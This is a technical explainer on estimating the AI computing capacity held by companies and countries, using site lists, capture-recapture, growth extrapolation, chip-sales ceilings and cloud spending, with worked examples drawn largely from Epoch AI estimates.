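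Satellite images reduce the dependence on announcements but leave different gaps. Epoch AI prioritizes the sites with the most computing capacity, uses a lower size threshold outside the US, and mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024. Its list therefore has few of the older halls where companies installed A100s and the first H100s. It also misses many sites below 100 MW, which Epoch AI thinks could add up to a significant amount of compute.

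So the worldwide coverage figure of 46% can't be applied to a single owner. The known clusters counted above make up 87% of SpaceXAI's estimated compute but 14% of OpenAI's, so dividing each lab's known compute by the same coverage figure would reverse their order.

Comparisons between countries are somewhat safer, because the coverage cancels out if it is the same for both. The ratio of US to Chinese compute on the 2025 list was 7.7 to 1 in H100e, which is also the best guess for the true ratio if the list covered both countries equally well. If it covered 20% of one country and 10% of the other, the true ratio would be about 4 to 1 or 15 to 1, depending on which country was better covered. Pilz and his co-authors believe that the distribution on their list is broadly representative, but that it covers government machines much better than corporate ones. Multiplying by 5 or 10 therefore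 probably gives too high a total for any country whose listed machines are mostly government ones.

### Scaling each group separately

A partial remedy is to divide the list into groups with similar coverage, scale each one, and add the results:

total = K₁ ÷ c₁ + K₂ ÷ c₂ + …

Suppose a list covers half the compute owned by the largest cloud companies and a fifth of everyone else's. A year later, analysts have a longer list and assume that coverage within each group has not changed.

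| Owners | First list (H100e) | Coverage | First total | Second list | Second total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest cloud companies | 6 million | 50% | 12 million | 10 million | 20 million |
| Everyone else | 1 million | 20% | 5 million | 4 million | 20 million |
| All | 7 million | 41% | 17 million | 14 million | 40 million |

An analyst who ignored the groups would divide the second list's 14 million by the old overall coverage of 41% and get 34 million. This is too low because the poorly covered group now makes up more of the total. The example starts with the five largest cloud companies holding 71% of the total, which matches Epoch AI's estimate of their share of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

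Grouping still requires an estimate of each group's coverage, and the method remains circular if that estimate comes from the group's current chip purchases. The multiplier is also unstable for a group with low coverage. With less than 4% of TPUs on the list, each TPU added raises the estimate by at least 25, and a new cluster of 10,000 raises it by 250,000 or more. It is better to estimate such a group directly from production or spending than to scale up a few entries.

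### Estimating coverage from the overlap of two lists

Capture-recapture can estimate coverage when the total is unknown. Ecologists catch some animals, tag and release them, and later count how many animals in a second catch have tags. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* explains that tags are unnecessary if each animal or patient can be identified by name, because merging two lists shows which names are on both.

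If n₁ sites are on the first list, n₂ on the second and m on both, the first list contains the fraction m ÷ n₂ of the sites on the second. If the two lists are independent, this fraction is also an estimate of the first list's coverage of all sites. Dividing n₁ by it gives the total number of sites:

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Suppose two teams map a country's AI data centers, one from satellite images and one from permits. Each finds 70 sites, and 38 of them are on both lists. The estimated total is 70 × 70 ÷ 38, or about 129 sites. Together the teams have found 102 different sites, so about 27 would still be missing. *Hepatitis A surveillance* counts cases of disease with a version of the formula corrected for small samples, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1, where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of entries on both. Here it gives 128 sites, with a 95% interval of 110 to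 146.

That interval accounts only for chance and assumes that the method's assumptions hold. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* lists four of them: the population is closed, entries can be matched reliably, the lists are independent of each other, and every case has the same chance of being on a list. None of the four holds fully for data centers.

The least realistic assumption is that every site is equally likely to be found. Suppose the invented country has 200 sites, 50 large and 150 small, and each team finds 80% of the large ones and 20% of the small ones. Each list then has 40 large sites and 30 small ones. Even if the teams work independently, about 32 large sites and 6 small ones will be on both lists, which gives the same totals as the example above, 70 sites per list and 38 on both. The formula gives 129 instead of 200 because both teams tend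 to find the same conspicuous sites, which makes their lists look more complete than they are.

If the teams know which sites are large, they can apply the formula to each group:

- Large sites: 40 × 40 ÷ 32 = 50
- Small sites: 30 × 30 ÷ 6 = 150

This recovers the correct total if the lists are independent within each group, a condition that *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) describes as an important relaxation of the usual assumption.

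Grouping doesn't help when both lists draw on the same news reports. If both teams found most of their small sites through the same articles, 24 of the 30 might be on both lists instead of 6, and the estimate for small sites would fall from 150 to 38. If the two lists were identical, the formula would give an estimate of zero missing sites. *On the Estimation of Homogeneous Population Size in a Complex Dual-record System* (2014) separates these two problems, correlation caused by information passing between lists and correlation caused by the nature of the things listed.

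Real lists of data centers have both problems. Epoch AI used its retired list of clusters to find entries for its newer list of sites, including Stargate Abilene, and both lists draw on news and company announcements. Their overlap would therefore be very weak evidence of how many sites neither list contains.

Positive dependence, where a site on one list is more likely to be on the other, makes N too low, and *On the estimation of population size* (2017) notes that this happens often in public health. Anyone confident that the dependence is positive can treat N as an approximate lower bound on the number of sites. Sun, Van Baelen, Plettinckx and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, develop this idea and show that even weak assumptions about the dependence can limit the range of possible totals. The strength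 of the dependence can't be measured from two lists alone. According to *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, testing the dependence between two sources requires at least a third.

N will be too high if the two lists tend to cover different sites or if matches are missed. A list of US permits and a list of announcements in Chinese would have almost no sites in common, so m would be tiny and N enormous. Epoch AI called one Microsoft site "Fayetteville" in 2025 and "Fairwater Atlanta" in 2026, and a team that treated these as different sites would undercount the overlap. In the example, missing five of the 38 matches would raise the estimate from 129 to 148.

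Even an exact count of sites doesn't give total compute, because sites differ in size. Suppose the large sites in the example have 200,000 H100e each and the small ones 10,000, for a true total of 11.5 million. The 102 known sites include 48 of the large ones and have 10.1 million H100e, which is 88% of the compute in 51% of the sites. An analyst who scaled that figure in proportion to all 200 sites would get 19.9 million, which is 73% too high. The analyst should instead estimate the missing compute by multiplying the number of missing sites by the size of a typical missing site, and the smallest sites on the list are the best guide to that size.

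### Carrying an old figure forward

Sometimes the available figure is complete but old. The usual approach is to multiply it by a growth rate. If C₀ is the old figure, g the growth per year and t the number of years since:

current total = C₀ × gᵗ

Friar gives OpenAI's compute as 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025. Extrapolating the threefold growth between the first two figures would have given 1.8 GW for 2025, about 5% below the disclosed figure.

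This success owes something to luck. A reported 0.2 GW could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25, and 0.6 could be anything from 0.55 to 0.65. The prediction is the 2024 figure squared, divided by the 2023 figure:

- Lowest: 0.55² ÷ 0.25 = 1.2 GW
- Highest: 0.65² ÷ 0.15 = 2.8 GW

Rounding alone therefore allows a range of more than a factor of two. Most of that range comes from the 2023 figure, which has only one significant digit and could be off by 25%. Friar also writes that compute grew 9.5-fold from 2023 to 2025, but this equals 1.9 ÷ 0.2, so it probably comes from the rounded figures and adds no precision.

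The prediction also assumes that growth is exponential, which two data points can't show. If OpenAI had added another 0.4 GW in 2025, as it did in 2024, it would have ended the year with 1.0 GW. Friar warns that growth "does not move in a perfectly smooth line".

With the third figure, the same calculation gives 6.0 GW for the end of 2026, or 5.3 to 6.9 GW after allowing for rounding. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts of 5–6 GW. For 2027, OpenAI has forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts, which Epoch AI illustrates with 12 GW. Reaching 12 GW would take 2.5-fold growth a year, whereas threefold growth would lead to 17 GW. Epoch AI doesn't think the existing evidence is enough to establish a stable trend.

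A growth rate also has to measure the same quantity as the figure it multiplies. OpenAI's power roughly tripled each year, but Epoch AI estimates that its computing capacity roughly quadrupled, because newer chips do more computation per watt. The estimates are 103,000 H100e in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.74 million in 2025. Tripling the 2024 figure gives 1.16 million, a third below the 2025 estimate. It is safer to project the power first, then convert it to computing capacity using the chip mix at the new date.

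Growth rates borrowed from elsewhere are even less reliable. The world's AI compute tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's grew faster. A company with a few very large sites grows in jumps, so a rate from a short period can mislead. By the figures above, SpaceX's nameplate capacity grew at an annualized rate of 3.8-fold in the second quarter of 2026 and 2.2-fold in the third.

The damage from a wrong growth rate depends on how old the figure is.

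| Age of the figure | Multiplier at 2-fold growth a year | At 3-fold | At 4-fold | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 1 year | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 years | 4 | 9 | 16 | 4 |

Assuming that the fleet grows fourfold a year instead of twofold makes little difference when updating a figure from last quarter. If the figure is a year old, that assumption doubles the estimate, as does assuming that a partial list covers 10% of the fleet instead of 20%.

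An old partial list has to be adjusted for both coverage and growth. The 2025 list had about 1.0 million H100e in March of that year, or 5 to 10 million after scaling by coverage. If the world's compute then grew at a threefold annual rate until the end of 2025 and at a twofold to threefold rate after that, it would have grown by a factor of 4.3 to 6.2 by early December 2026, for a total of 22 to 63 million H100e. This range includes the 34 million implied by Epoch AI's current list, but its top is almost three times its bottom, and it still depends on chip sales because the coverage figure was based on them.

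## Upper bounds from chip sales and production

Nobody can run a chip that was never made. A list of sites leaves out whatever analysts have missed, but a chip maker's revenue includes every chip it sold, wherever the chip went. Supply therefore limits the total from above. For any date:

running ≤ sold ≤ produced

Epoch AI's totals leave out Nvidia's inventory, which includes chips it has produced but not sold. That inventory was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, about 30% of Nvidia's recent quarterly sales.

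Most makers don't publish how many chips they sell, so the ceiling is an estimate. It is a strict upper bound only if it doesn't underestimate any maker's sales.

### From revenue to chips

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI hardware every quarter but usually not the number of chips. Epoch AI gets from one to the other in four steps:

1. Start with the quarter's "Compute" revenue, which excludes networking equipment, and deduct 1–5% for software and cloud services.
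2. Split the rest among chip types, using Nvidia's comments to investors.
3. Divide each chip type's revenue by its average price, which comes from press reports and analysts.
4. Convert the chips to H100e.

As a simplified example, Nvidia's compute revenue in the fiscal year to January 2025 was $102.3 billion, of which about $99 billion was hardware. Around 13% of that came from the China-market H20, $11 billion came from Blackwell chips, which had just gone on sale, and the rest came from other Hopper chips.

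| Chip | Revenue | Average price | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $75 billion | $28,000 | 2.7 million | 2.7 million |
| H20 | $13 billion | $12,200 | 1.1 million | 0.16 million |
| B200 | $11 billion | $37,000 | 0.3 million | 0.75 million |

H20s were about a quarter of the chips but only 4% of the compute. Blackwells were 7% of the chips and 21% of the compute, so a small error in their share of revenue has a large effect on the total.

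Prices are the weakest input. Press reports have put the H100 anywhere from $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some include the rest of the server. Epoch AI assumes $30,000 in 2023, falling to $26,000 in 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided a rare check when he said that by October 2025 the company had sold 4 million Hoppers outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI's split of the revenue gives about $126 billion for the same chips, and its model gives 4.3 million of them, which is close to Huang's count. A ceiling based on revenue alone would have to use the lowest plausible price. At $22,000 per chip, $126 billion would mean 5.7 million Hoppers, over 40% more than Nvidia says it sold.

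Huang also showed a figure of 6 million Blackwell GPUs, but he counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately, so the usual count is 3 million. Epoch AI's model has 2.54 million. At 2.53 H100e per Blackwell, Hoppers and Blackwells total 10.7 million H100e in the model and 11.6 million in Nvidia's figures. Epoch AI left this difference unresolved because its aim was a good overall model. Nvidia's higher figures are the safer choice for an upper bound.

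### TPUs, Trainium and Huawei

Google doesn't sell its TPUs, so their number can't be estimated from Google's sales revenue. But Google buys them from Broadcom, a chip company that turns Google's designs into finished chips and reports its revenue. In 2025 Broadcom's revenue from AI chips and networking was $20 billion. About 65% of that, or $13 billion, came from custom accelerators, and Epoch AI attributes roughly $12 billion to Google.

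The price per chip comes from the cost of its parts and Broadcom's profit margin:

price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − margin)

A TPUv7 that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $12,500 at a 60% margin. Epoch AI's median price estimate is $12,000 for that chip and $4,100 for the older v6e, so Google could have bought 1.0 million TPUv7s or 2.9 million v6es with its $12 billion. The mix of generations affects total compute even more than it affects chip counts. When Epoch AI revised its assumptions in January 2026 about how fast Broadcom switches from one generation to the next, the estimated number of TPUs rose by 5% and their estimated compute by 36%.

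Amazon announced in February 2026 that Trainium2 had "1.4 million chips landed", which may mean delivered or running. Epoch AI had previously inferred about 2.5 million from the size of Amazon's data centers. The correction lowered the estimated world total by more than 700,000 H100e. The lower figure also fits estimates of supply. Morgan Stanley had forecast that TSMC, which manufactures the chips, would make 1.1 million Trainium2s in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that about 300,000 were delivered in 2024.

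Huawei publishes neither unit sales nor usable revenue figures, so Epoch AI combines outside analysts' estimates. Its totals are about 450,000 Ascend chips for 2024 and 800,000 for 2025, or 180,000 and 530,000 H100e. Epoch AI estimates AMD's sales with a revenue model like the one it uses for Nvidia, and takes its figures for Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer, mostly from the company's annual report.

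Production capacity provides another check on sales estimates. Every accelerator needs advanced silicon, fast memory and packaging, all of which have been scarce, so a sales estimate that requires more packaging than the industry can supply must be too high. Epoch AI also estimates what share of the world's capacity for these components Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon use.

### The world total

Sales across all makers add up to about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Nvidia accounts for over 13 million, Google's TPUs for 3.7 million, Trainium2 for 0.9 million and Huawei for 0.7 million. Most of the rest is AMD.

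The figure of 20 million H100e is a central estimate. Epoch AI believes that the makers it omits, such as Intel, Cerebras and Meta's in-house chip program, have less than 10% of the world's AI compute. Allowing for a full 10% adds 2.2 million H100e, and using Nvidia's own count of its chips adds 0.9 million. A cautious ceiling for the end of 2025 is therefore about 23 million. The number still in use could also be below 20 million, because Epoch AI does not subtract chips that have failed or been retired.

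The total has since roughly doubled. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts sales in the last quarter of 2025 at about 4.5 million H100e, and *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) found that quarterly sales had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, makers sold another 22 million in the first three quarters of 2026, bringing the total to about 42 million by the end of September. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Applying that growth to the 15.5 million sold by September 2025 gives almost the same total, 40 million.

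Smooth growth rates hide jumps in individual makers' shipments. Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimate that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with a total compute of about 2 million H100e, twice that of the quarter before. Voronoi's figure for Google in the last quarter of 2025 is 976,000 H100e, so the TPU compute shipped per quarter was about the same two quarters later and then doubled in the next.

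Some published totals are not usable, such as the 44 million H100e that *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) seems to imply. Liang described sites with about 12 million H100e as 27% of the world's deployed compute in July 2026, but the 12 million included sites under construction, so it and the 27% probably don't describe the same chips.

### Subtracting chips that aren't running yet

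If every chip takes one quarter to install, the chips running at the end of 2025 are those sold by the end of September. Subtracting the 4.5 million sold in the last quarter from the total of 20 million leaves 15.5 million, close to the 16 million from Epoch AI mentioned earlier. If installation takes two quarters, the figure falls to about 12 million.

An estimator who has no quarterly sales can use the growth rate instead. If the stock of chips grows by a factor g each year and the lag is L years:

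running = sold ÷ g^L

Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found 3.3-fold annual growth since 2022. That rate gives 14.8 million for a lag of one quarter and 11.0 million for a lag of two. Epoch AI's figure for 2025, threefold growth, gives 15.2 million and 11.5 million for the same lags. All four results are slightly too low because growth had slowed by the end of the year, so recent sales made up a smaller share of the total than the formula assumes.

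An upper bound on running chips should use the shortest plausible lag before chips start running. The low end of Epoch AI's range is half a quarter, which gives an upper bound of about 17.7 million running chips out of the 20 million.

Using one typical lag for all chips can mislead badly, as an extreme case from Epoch AI illustrates. Suppose that two-thirds of chips wait a year and the other third start immediately. If makers had sold 6.7 million H100e by the end of 2024 and 20 million a year later, the number running at the end of 2025 would be:

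⅓ × 20 million + ⅔ × 6.7 million = 11.1 million

Applying a lag of one year to every chip, which is what most chips experience, would give only 6.7 million. Using the average lag of eight months would give 9.6 million, which is still too low. As long as growth is exponential, applying the average lag to every chip always gives an underestimate, because the chips with short lags come from the newest and largest batches and add more to the total than the chips with long lags take away.

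The delay between buying chips and running them also differs between companies. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave owned 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025 and was running 781,000 (92%) of them. For Google, it assumes 69%. The CoreWeave figure is also partly an assumption, but a reasonable one, because the company added 260 MW in the last quarter of 2025 and buying the chips three months early would have left billions of dollars of hardware idle. If Google had deployed its chips as quickly, it would have had 4.6 million H100e running instead of 3.4 million.

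Delays can also affect the whole industry at once, as with the overheating GB200 racks of early 2025. Epoch AI argues that such a bottleneck can't last long without reducing chip sales, because customers won't keep paying for hardware they can't install. By this reasoning, continued sales growth is evidence that customers installed the earlier chips. The argument doesn't apply to the latest quarters, when customers may still be buying ahead to secure supply.

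### One company's ceiling by subtraction

Since the owners' holdings can't add up to more than the world total, a ceiling for one owner follows from the floors of the others:

company's ceiling = world total − sum of all other owners' floors

The table below lists lower bounds that don't depend on Epoch AI's chip sales model, to set an upper bound on what Google owned at the end of 2025.

| Owner | Floor (H100e) | Evidence |
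|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 830,000 | Its Trainium2 count, less 10% because the date was February |
| CoreWeave | 580,000 | 850 MW of disclosed capacity, treated as all Hoppers |
| SpaceX | 490,000 | Satellite images from October 2025 |
| Oracle | 250,000 | Two buildings at Stargate Abilene |
| Tesla | 120,000 | Its own presentation to investors |
| Total | 2.3 million | |

The calculation should start from 20.9 million H100e, which includes the Blackwells missing from Epoch AI's model. It can leave out chips from the makers that Epoch AI omits, since those chips are presumably not Google's. Subtracting 2.3 million gives an upper bound of 18.6 million H100e, nearly four times the best guess of 5.0 million.

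The ceiling is loose because the calculation counts Microsoft's and Meta's holdings as zero, although both are certainly large. It therefore counts every chip that can't be attributed to another owner as Google's. Subtracting the low ends of Epoch AI's intervals for Meta (1.87 million) and for Huawei's sales (0.58 million) would lower the ceiling to about 16 million, but these are 90% intervals, so the result would no longer be a strict bound. Subtraction gives a tight ceiling only when the other owners' lower bounds add up to most of the world total.

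### Tightening the ceiling with customer shares

Knowing what share of each maker's chips a company bought helps far more. Until the end of 2025, Google owned all TPUs, so its ceiling is the total number of TPUs plus its share of Nvidia's chips. (It isn't known to have bought AMD's AI chips in quantity.)

Nvidia regularly reports its largest customers' combined share of data center revenue, but not their individual shares. For most of 2025 it attributed about 50% of that revenue to "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia changed the category to "hyperscalers", which also includes Meta, and reported slightly over 50%. Meta accounted for about 13% of Nvidia's sales, so the other four companies' combined share must have fallen to around 40%.

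Bloomberg has estimated individual companies' shares of Nvidia's total revenue. Omdia, a research firm, estimated how many chips each company bought in 2024: 485,000 for Microsoft, 224,000 for Meta, 196,000 for Amazon, 169,000 for Google and 125,000 for Oracle. Epoch AI scaled Omdia's numbers so that the five companies add up to 45% of Nvidia's revenue, which matches Bloomberg's total. The two sources therefore agree independently only on the ratios between companies, since their totals match because of the scaling.

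| Company | Bloomberg, share of total revenue | Omdia, scaled | Share of data center revenue, 2024 | Epoch AI's share for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 18% | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 8.4% | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 7.4% | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 5.6% | 6.3% | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | – | 4.7% | 5% | 7–8% |

The fourth column is higher than the second and third because large cloud companies don't buy gaming chips. Data center products were 88% of Nvidia's revenue, so 19% of total revenue is about 21% of data center revenue.

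These shares don't fit Nvidia's statements for 2025. Microsoft, Amazon and Google had a combined 37%, so Oracle would have needed 13% to bring the group to 50%. Oracle's capital spending was about half of Meta's, which suggests a share of 6%, or a little more because Oracle leases its buildings and spends nearly everything on equipment. Epoch AI closed most of the gap by raising its estimate for Oracle to 7–8% and adding a few points for Amazon and Google. It also raised Meta's share, because 11% would imply that the fraction of Meta's capital spending going to Nvidia fell during an AI boom. The four cloud companies' combined share averages about 47% over the year, including the weaker last quarter.

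The reconciliation rules out a large error in one company's share unless there are opposite errors in the others. If Google had bought 15% of Nvidia's output, the other companies would have had to buy much less than their own spending suggests. Smaller errors are still possible, since moving two percentage points from Amazon to Google would fit Nvidia's statements equally well.

A share of revenue also has to become a share of chips. Large customers pay less, so they get more chips for the same money. If they buy a fraction h of the chips at a discount d, their number of chips exceeds what their spending implies by this factor:

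(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With h at 50% and a discount of 5–10%, the correction is 3–6%.

Google's 9% share of Nvidia's chips is about 1.2 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 0.95 to 1.58 million. Its TPUs add 3.7 million (3.07 to 4.55 million). The upper ends of the two intervals sum to 6.1 million, a third of the ceiling obtained by subtraction. Epoch AI's interval for the total ends at 5.85 million because Epoch samples the two figures independently, and both are unlikely to be at their upper ends at once.

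Epoch AI points out that intervals for different owners share some of their error. Meta's interval for Nvidia chips, 1.42 to 2.37 million H100e, overlaps with Google's, but the overlap doesn't make it plausible that Google had more Nvidia chips than Meta. If Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch AI estimates, both companies' figures rise, and Meta's larger share keeps it ahead.

From 2026 on, TPU production is no longer an upper bound for Google alone, because Anthropic is buying TPUs too. Anthropic ordered $21 billion of them from Broadcom, whose chief executive has spoken of 1 GW for Anthropic in 2026. Epoch AI converts that 1 GW to about 600,000 chips, or 10–20% of the year's expected TPU output.

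### From Google's chips to DeepMind's compute

An upper bound on the compute Google owns is a poor guide to how much its AI lab, DeepMind, can use. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind had 1.6 million of Google's 5.0 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.01 to 2.55 million. It assumes that 69% of Google's chips, or 3.4 million H100e, were running and that DeepMind had 46% of those, including the chips that serve its Gemini models to users.

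The 46% combines one disclosure and two guesses:

DeepMind's fraction = c × a + (1 − c) × b

c is the share of Google's compute that goes to its cloud business, which Alphabet's finance chief put at around half. DeepMind's compute includes a share a of that compute (median 35%), because the cloud business also runs Gemini for corporate customers, and a share b of the rest (median 57%). The last column below gives DeepMind's compute when one input moves across its range and the others stay at their central values.

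| Input | 90% range | DeepMind's compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute that Google owns | 4.25–5.85 million | 1.35–1.86 million |
| Share of it running | 55–88% | 1.26–2.02 million |
| Cloud's part of the total (c) | 45–55% | 1.54–1.62 million |
| DeepMind's share of the cloud half (a) | 20–61% | 1.32–2.03 million |
| DeepMind's share of the other half (b) | 40–81% | 1.29–1.99 million |

Most of the uncertainty in the estimate of DeepMind's compute comes from the two guessed inputs, and very little comes from the only input that Alphabet disclosed. Moving both guesses from the bottom to the top of their ranges raises the estimate from 1.0 million to 2.4 million H100e, which covers nearly the whole published interval.

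Some evidence supports the guesses. For the cloud half, Epoch AI reasons that Google had fewer corporate AI customers than OpenAI or Anthropic, so serving them probably took less than 1 million H100e. For the other half, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training took about 40% of all Google's compute. That is hard to reconcile with Alphabet's statement, because training doesn't count as cloud and only 10% of the total would remain for search, advertising, YouTube and the consumer version of Gemini. Either the 40% is too high or SemiAnalysis and Alphabet use different definitions.

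The upper end of 2.55 million therefore depends on a judgment about how Google divides its chips. Supply alone would cap DeepMind's compute at everything Google had running, up to 4.55 million H100e.

The same problem applies to estimates for Meta's lab. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e and had 1.7 million running, but many of those chips run the systems that select posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram users. Epoch AI attributes about half to Meta Superintelligence Labs, with a range of 33% to 80% that it calls "pretty rough", and adds a small amount of rented capacity. The result is 1.0 million H100e, with an interval of 0.6 to 1.6 million. The estimate relies mainly on SemiAnalysis's model and a podcast remark that 50–60% of Meta's GPUs went to recommendations.

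### Why the ceiling is weaker for China

A country has to make or import its chips, so supply should give a good upper bound on its compute, but much of China's supply is unreported or disputed. The low and high columns below use the lowest and highest estimates that Epoch AI cites for Huawei, and Epoch AI's own range for smuggling.

| Chips that reached China by the end of 2025 | Low (H100e) | High (H100e) |
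|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips sold officially | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Huawei, 2024 | 70,000 | 200,000 |
| Huawei, 2025 | 150,000 | 560,000 |
| Cambricon | 35,000 | 35,000 |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | 300,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Total | about 1.0 million | about 2.8 million |

Smuggling accounts for most of the width of the range. It moves chips between countries but doesn't affect the world total, because Nvidia books the revenue whoever ends up with them. Epoch AI assumes that no smuggled chips came from the largest cloud companies, CoreWeave or xAI, and that most passed through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies. Known cases cover little of the range. American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting between $500 million and $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers. Even $2.5 billion would buy only about 70,000 H100e at typical H100 server prices, or perhaps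 twice that in Blackwells.

Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output range from 200,000 chips (US Commerce Department) to 805,000 (SemiAnalysis). Epoch AI suspects that the Commerce Department counted only chips made entirely in China, while Huawei was also using silicon it had imported from TSMC. It leans toward SemiAnalysis's estimate because it is more detailed. Epoch AI's 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000 H100e looks too narrow, because it excludes the financial firm Bernstein's estimate of 350,000 of each of Huawei's two main chips, or about 390,000 H100e. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei sold everything it made.

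Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, as ByteDance does from Oracle, so figures for Chinese imports and production don't give an upper bound on the compute they can use. The 1 million H100e of foreign cloud capacity mentioned earlier is more than the total for all the chips Huawei sold in 2024 and 2025.

Two other figures fall inside the range of 1.0 to 2.8 million. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 10% of the world's compute since 2022 has ended up in China, which would be 2 million of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. The Chinese industry ministry's total for the same date is about 1.6 million H100e at 16 bits. By Epoch AI's central estimates, official Nvidia sales and chips from Huawei and Cambricon add up to only about 1.1 million. Smuggled chips could explain the difference, but so could older chips or chips from Chinese makers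 that Epoch AI doesn't track.

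## Estimating compute from spending and contracts

A lab that rents its chips pays for them by the hour, so its bill gives an estimate of its compute that doesn't depend on counting chips or megawatts:

H100e = yearly spending rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760)

A year has 8,760 hours, so at $2 per H100e-hour, renting one H100e costs $17,520 a year, and $1 billion a year rents about 57,000. If the assumed price is half the true price, the estimate will be twice the true number.

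The price has to be per H100e, not per chip. In the August 2025 survey mentioned earlier, a GB200 cost $3.30 an hour, more than twice as much as an H100. But a GB200 equals 2.53 H100e, so each H100e cost $1.30 an hour, the same as an H100.

### From annual totals to a year-end rate

Spending figures usually cover a whole year, while fleet estimates are for a particular date. A company that is growing quickly spends at a much higher rate in December than its annual total suggests. If spending rises by a constant percentage, from a total of A in one year to B in the next, with g = B ÷ A, then:

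- Rate at the end of the first year = B × ln g ÷ (g − 1)
- Rate at the end of the second year = g × B × ln g ÷ (g − 1)

Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, so g is about 2.4. The last column below shows the result if spending instead rose by the same number of dollars each month.

| Year | Annual total | Year-end rate, constant percentage | Year-end rate, straight line |
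|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $6.8 billion | $10.2 billion | $11.6 billion |
| 2025 | $16.3 billion | $24.4 billion | $21.1 billion |

Putting the 2025 total directly into the formula would underestimate OpenAI's year-end compute by about a third. The choice between the two growth curves makes a smaller difference, 14–16%. The rate for the end of 2024 is more reliable than the one for the end of 2025 because it falls between two known annual totals.

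### The test on OpenAI

OpenAI is a good test case because it also disclosed its power. Epoch AI ran both calculations for the same two dates. The 90% intervals are in brackets.

| Date | From spending (H100e) | From power (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) | 1.74 million (1.24–2.17 million) |

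The results for 2025 are only 6% apart. For 2024, spending gives 32% more than power.

Old contracts could explain the 2024 gap. If OpenAI was spending $10.2 billion a year on 384,000 H100e, it was paying about $3.00 per H100e-hour. According to Epoch AI, the price of one-year H100 rentals was roughly that much in 2023 and fell to the low $2s during 2024. OpenAI mostly rents on long contracts, so it may still have been paying 2023 prices. The bill may also have included services other than chip time.

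The 2025 match is useful evidence because the two methods have different inputs. One uses OpenAI's own power figure and Nvidia's sales mix, and the other uses reported spending and rental prices. It would take a coincidence for both to be wrong by a factor of two in the same direction. But the match doesn't mean the total is accurate to within 6%, since the spending estimate could have been 1.2 or 2.3 million and still been consistent with the power estimate.

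The spending estimate also does little to settle whether OpenAI's 1.9 GW was IT power or facility power. The facility reading gives about 1.27 million H100e, which is within the spending estimate's interval. By a rough calculation, a spending estimate of 1.64 million is 1.5 to 2 times as likely under the IT reading, which would lower a 20% prior probability for the facility reading to between 11% and 14%.

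Both methods could also miss the same compute. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and OpenAI did not pay for that capacity before 2026, so estimates based on its spending exclude it. Epoch AI thinks the power figures probably exclude it too, and that it could be as large as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Agreement between the two estimates therefore does not show that the missing compute is small.

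OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 provide a rough check on the $16.3 billion figure for all its cloud compute. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, cites these accounts, which became public through the journalist Ed Zitron. Costs were $34 billion, and close to half of that, nearly $17 billion, went to Microsoft. OpenAI also rented from Oracle and CoreWeave, but some of the money paid to Microsoft was probably a share of OpenAI's revenue. The $16.3 billion is therefore plausible, though the true figure could be a few billion higher.

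### Limits on spending that nobody disclosed

A company's total spending in a category sets an upper limit on any undisclosed part of it. SpaceX hasn't disclosed how much xAI paid for rented compute, but it spent $1.176 billion on AI research and development in 2024, including whatever xAI paid to rent chips for research. At $2 per H100e-hour, xAI could have rented an average of at most about 67,000 H100e for research over the year.

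The real number was surely below this $1.176 billion limit, which also includes salaries, data, research at the social network X and perhaps $300 million of depreciation on Colossus 1. At OpenAI, compute was only about $8 billion of the $19 billion spent on research in 2025. The limit excludes chips that xAI rented to serve users, but Epoch AI still thinks it is probably higher than xAI's whole cloud bill. At the low end, the 20,000 H100s that xAI rented from Oracle would have cost about $350 million a year at $2 an hour each.

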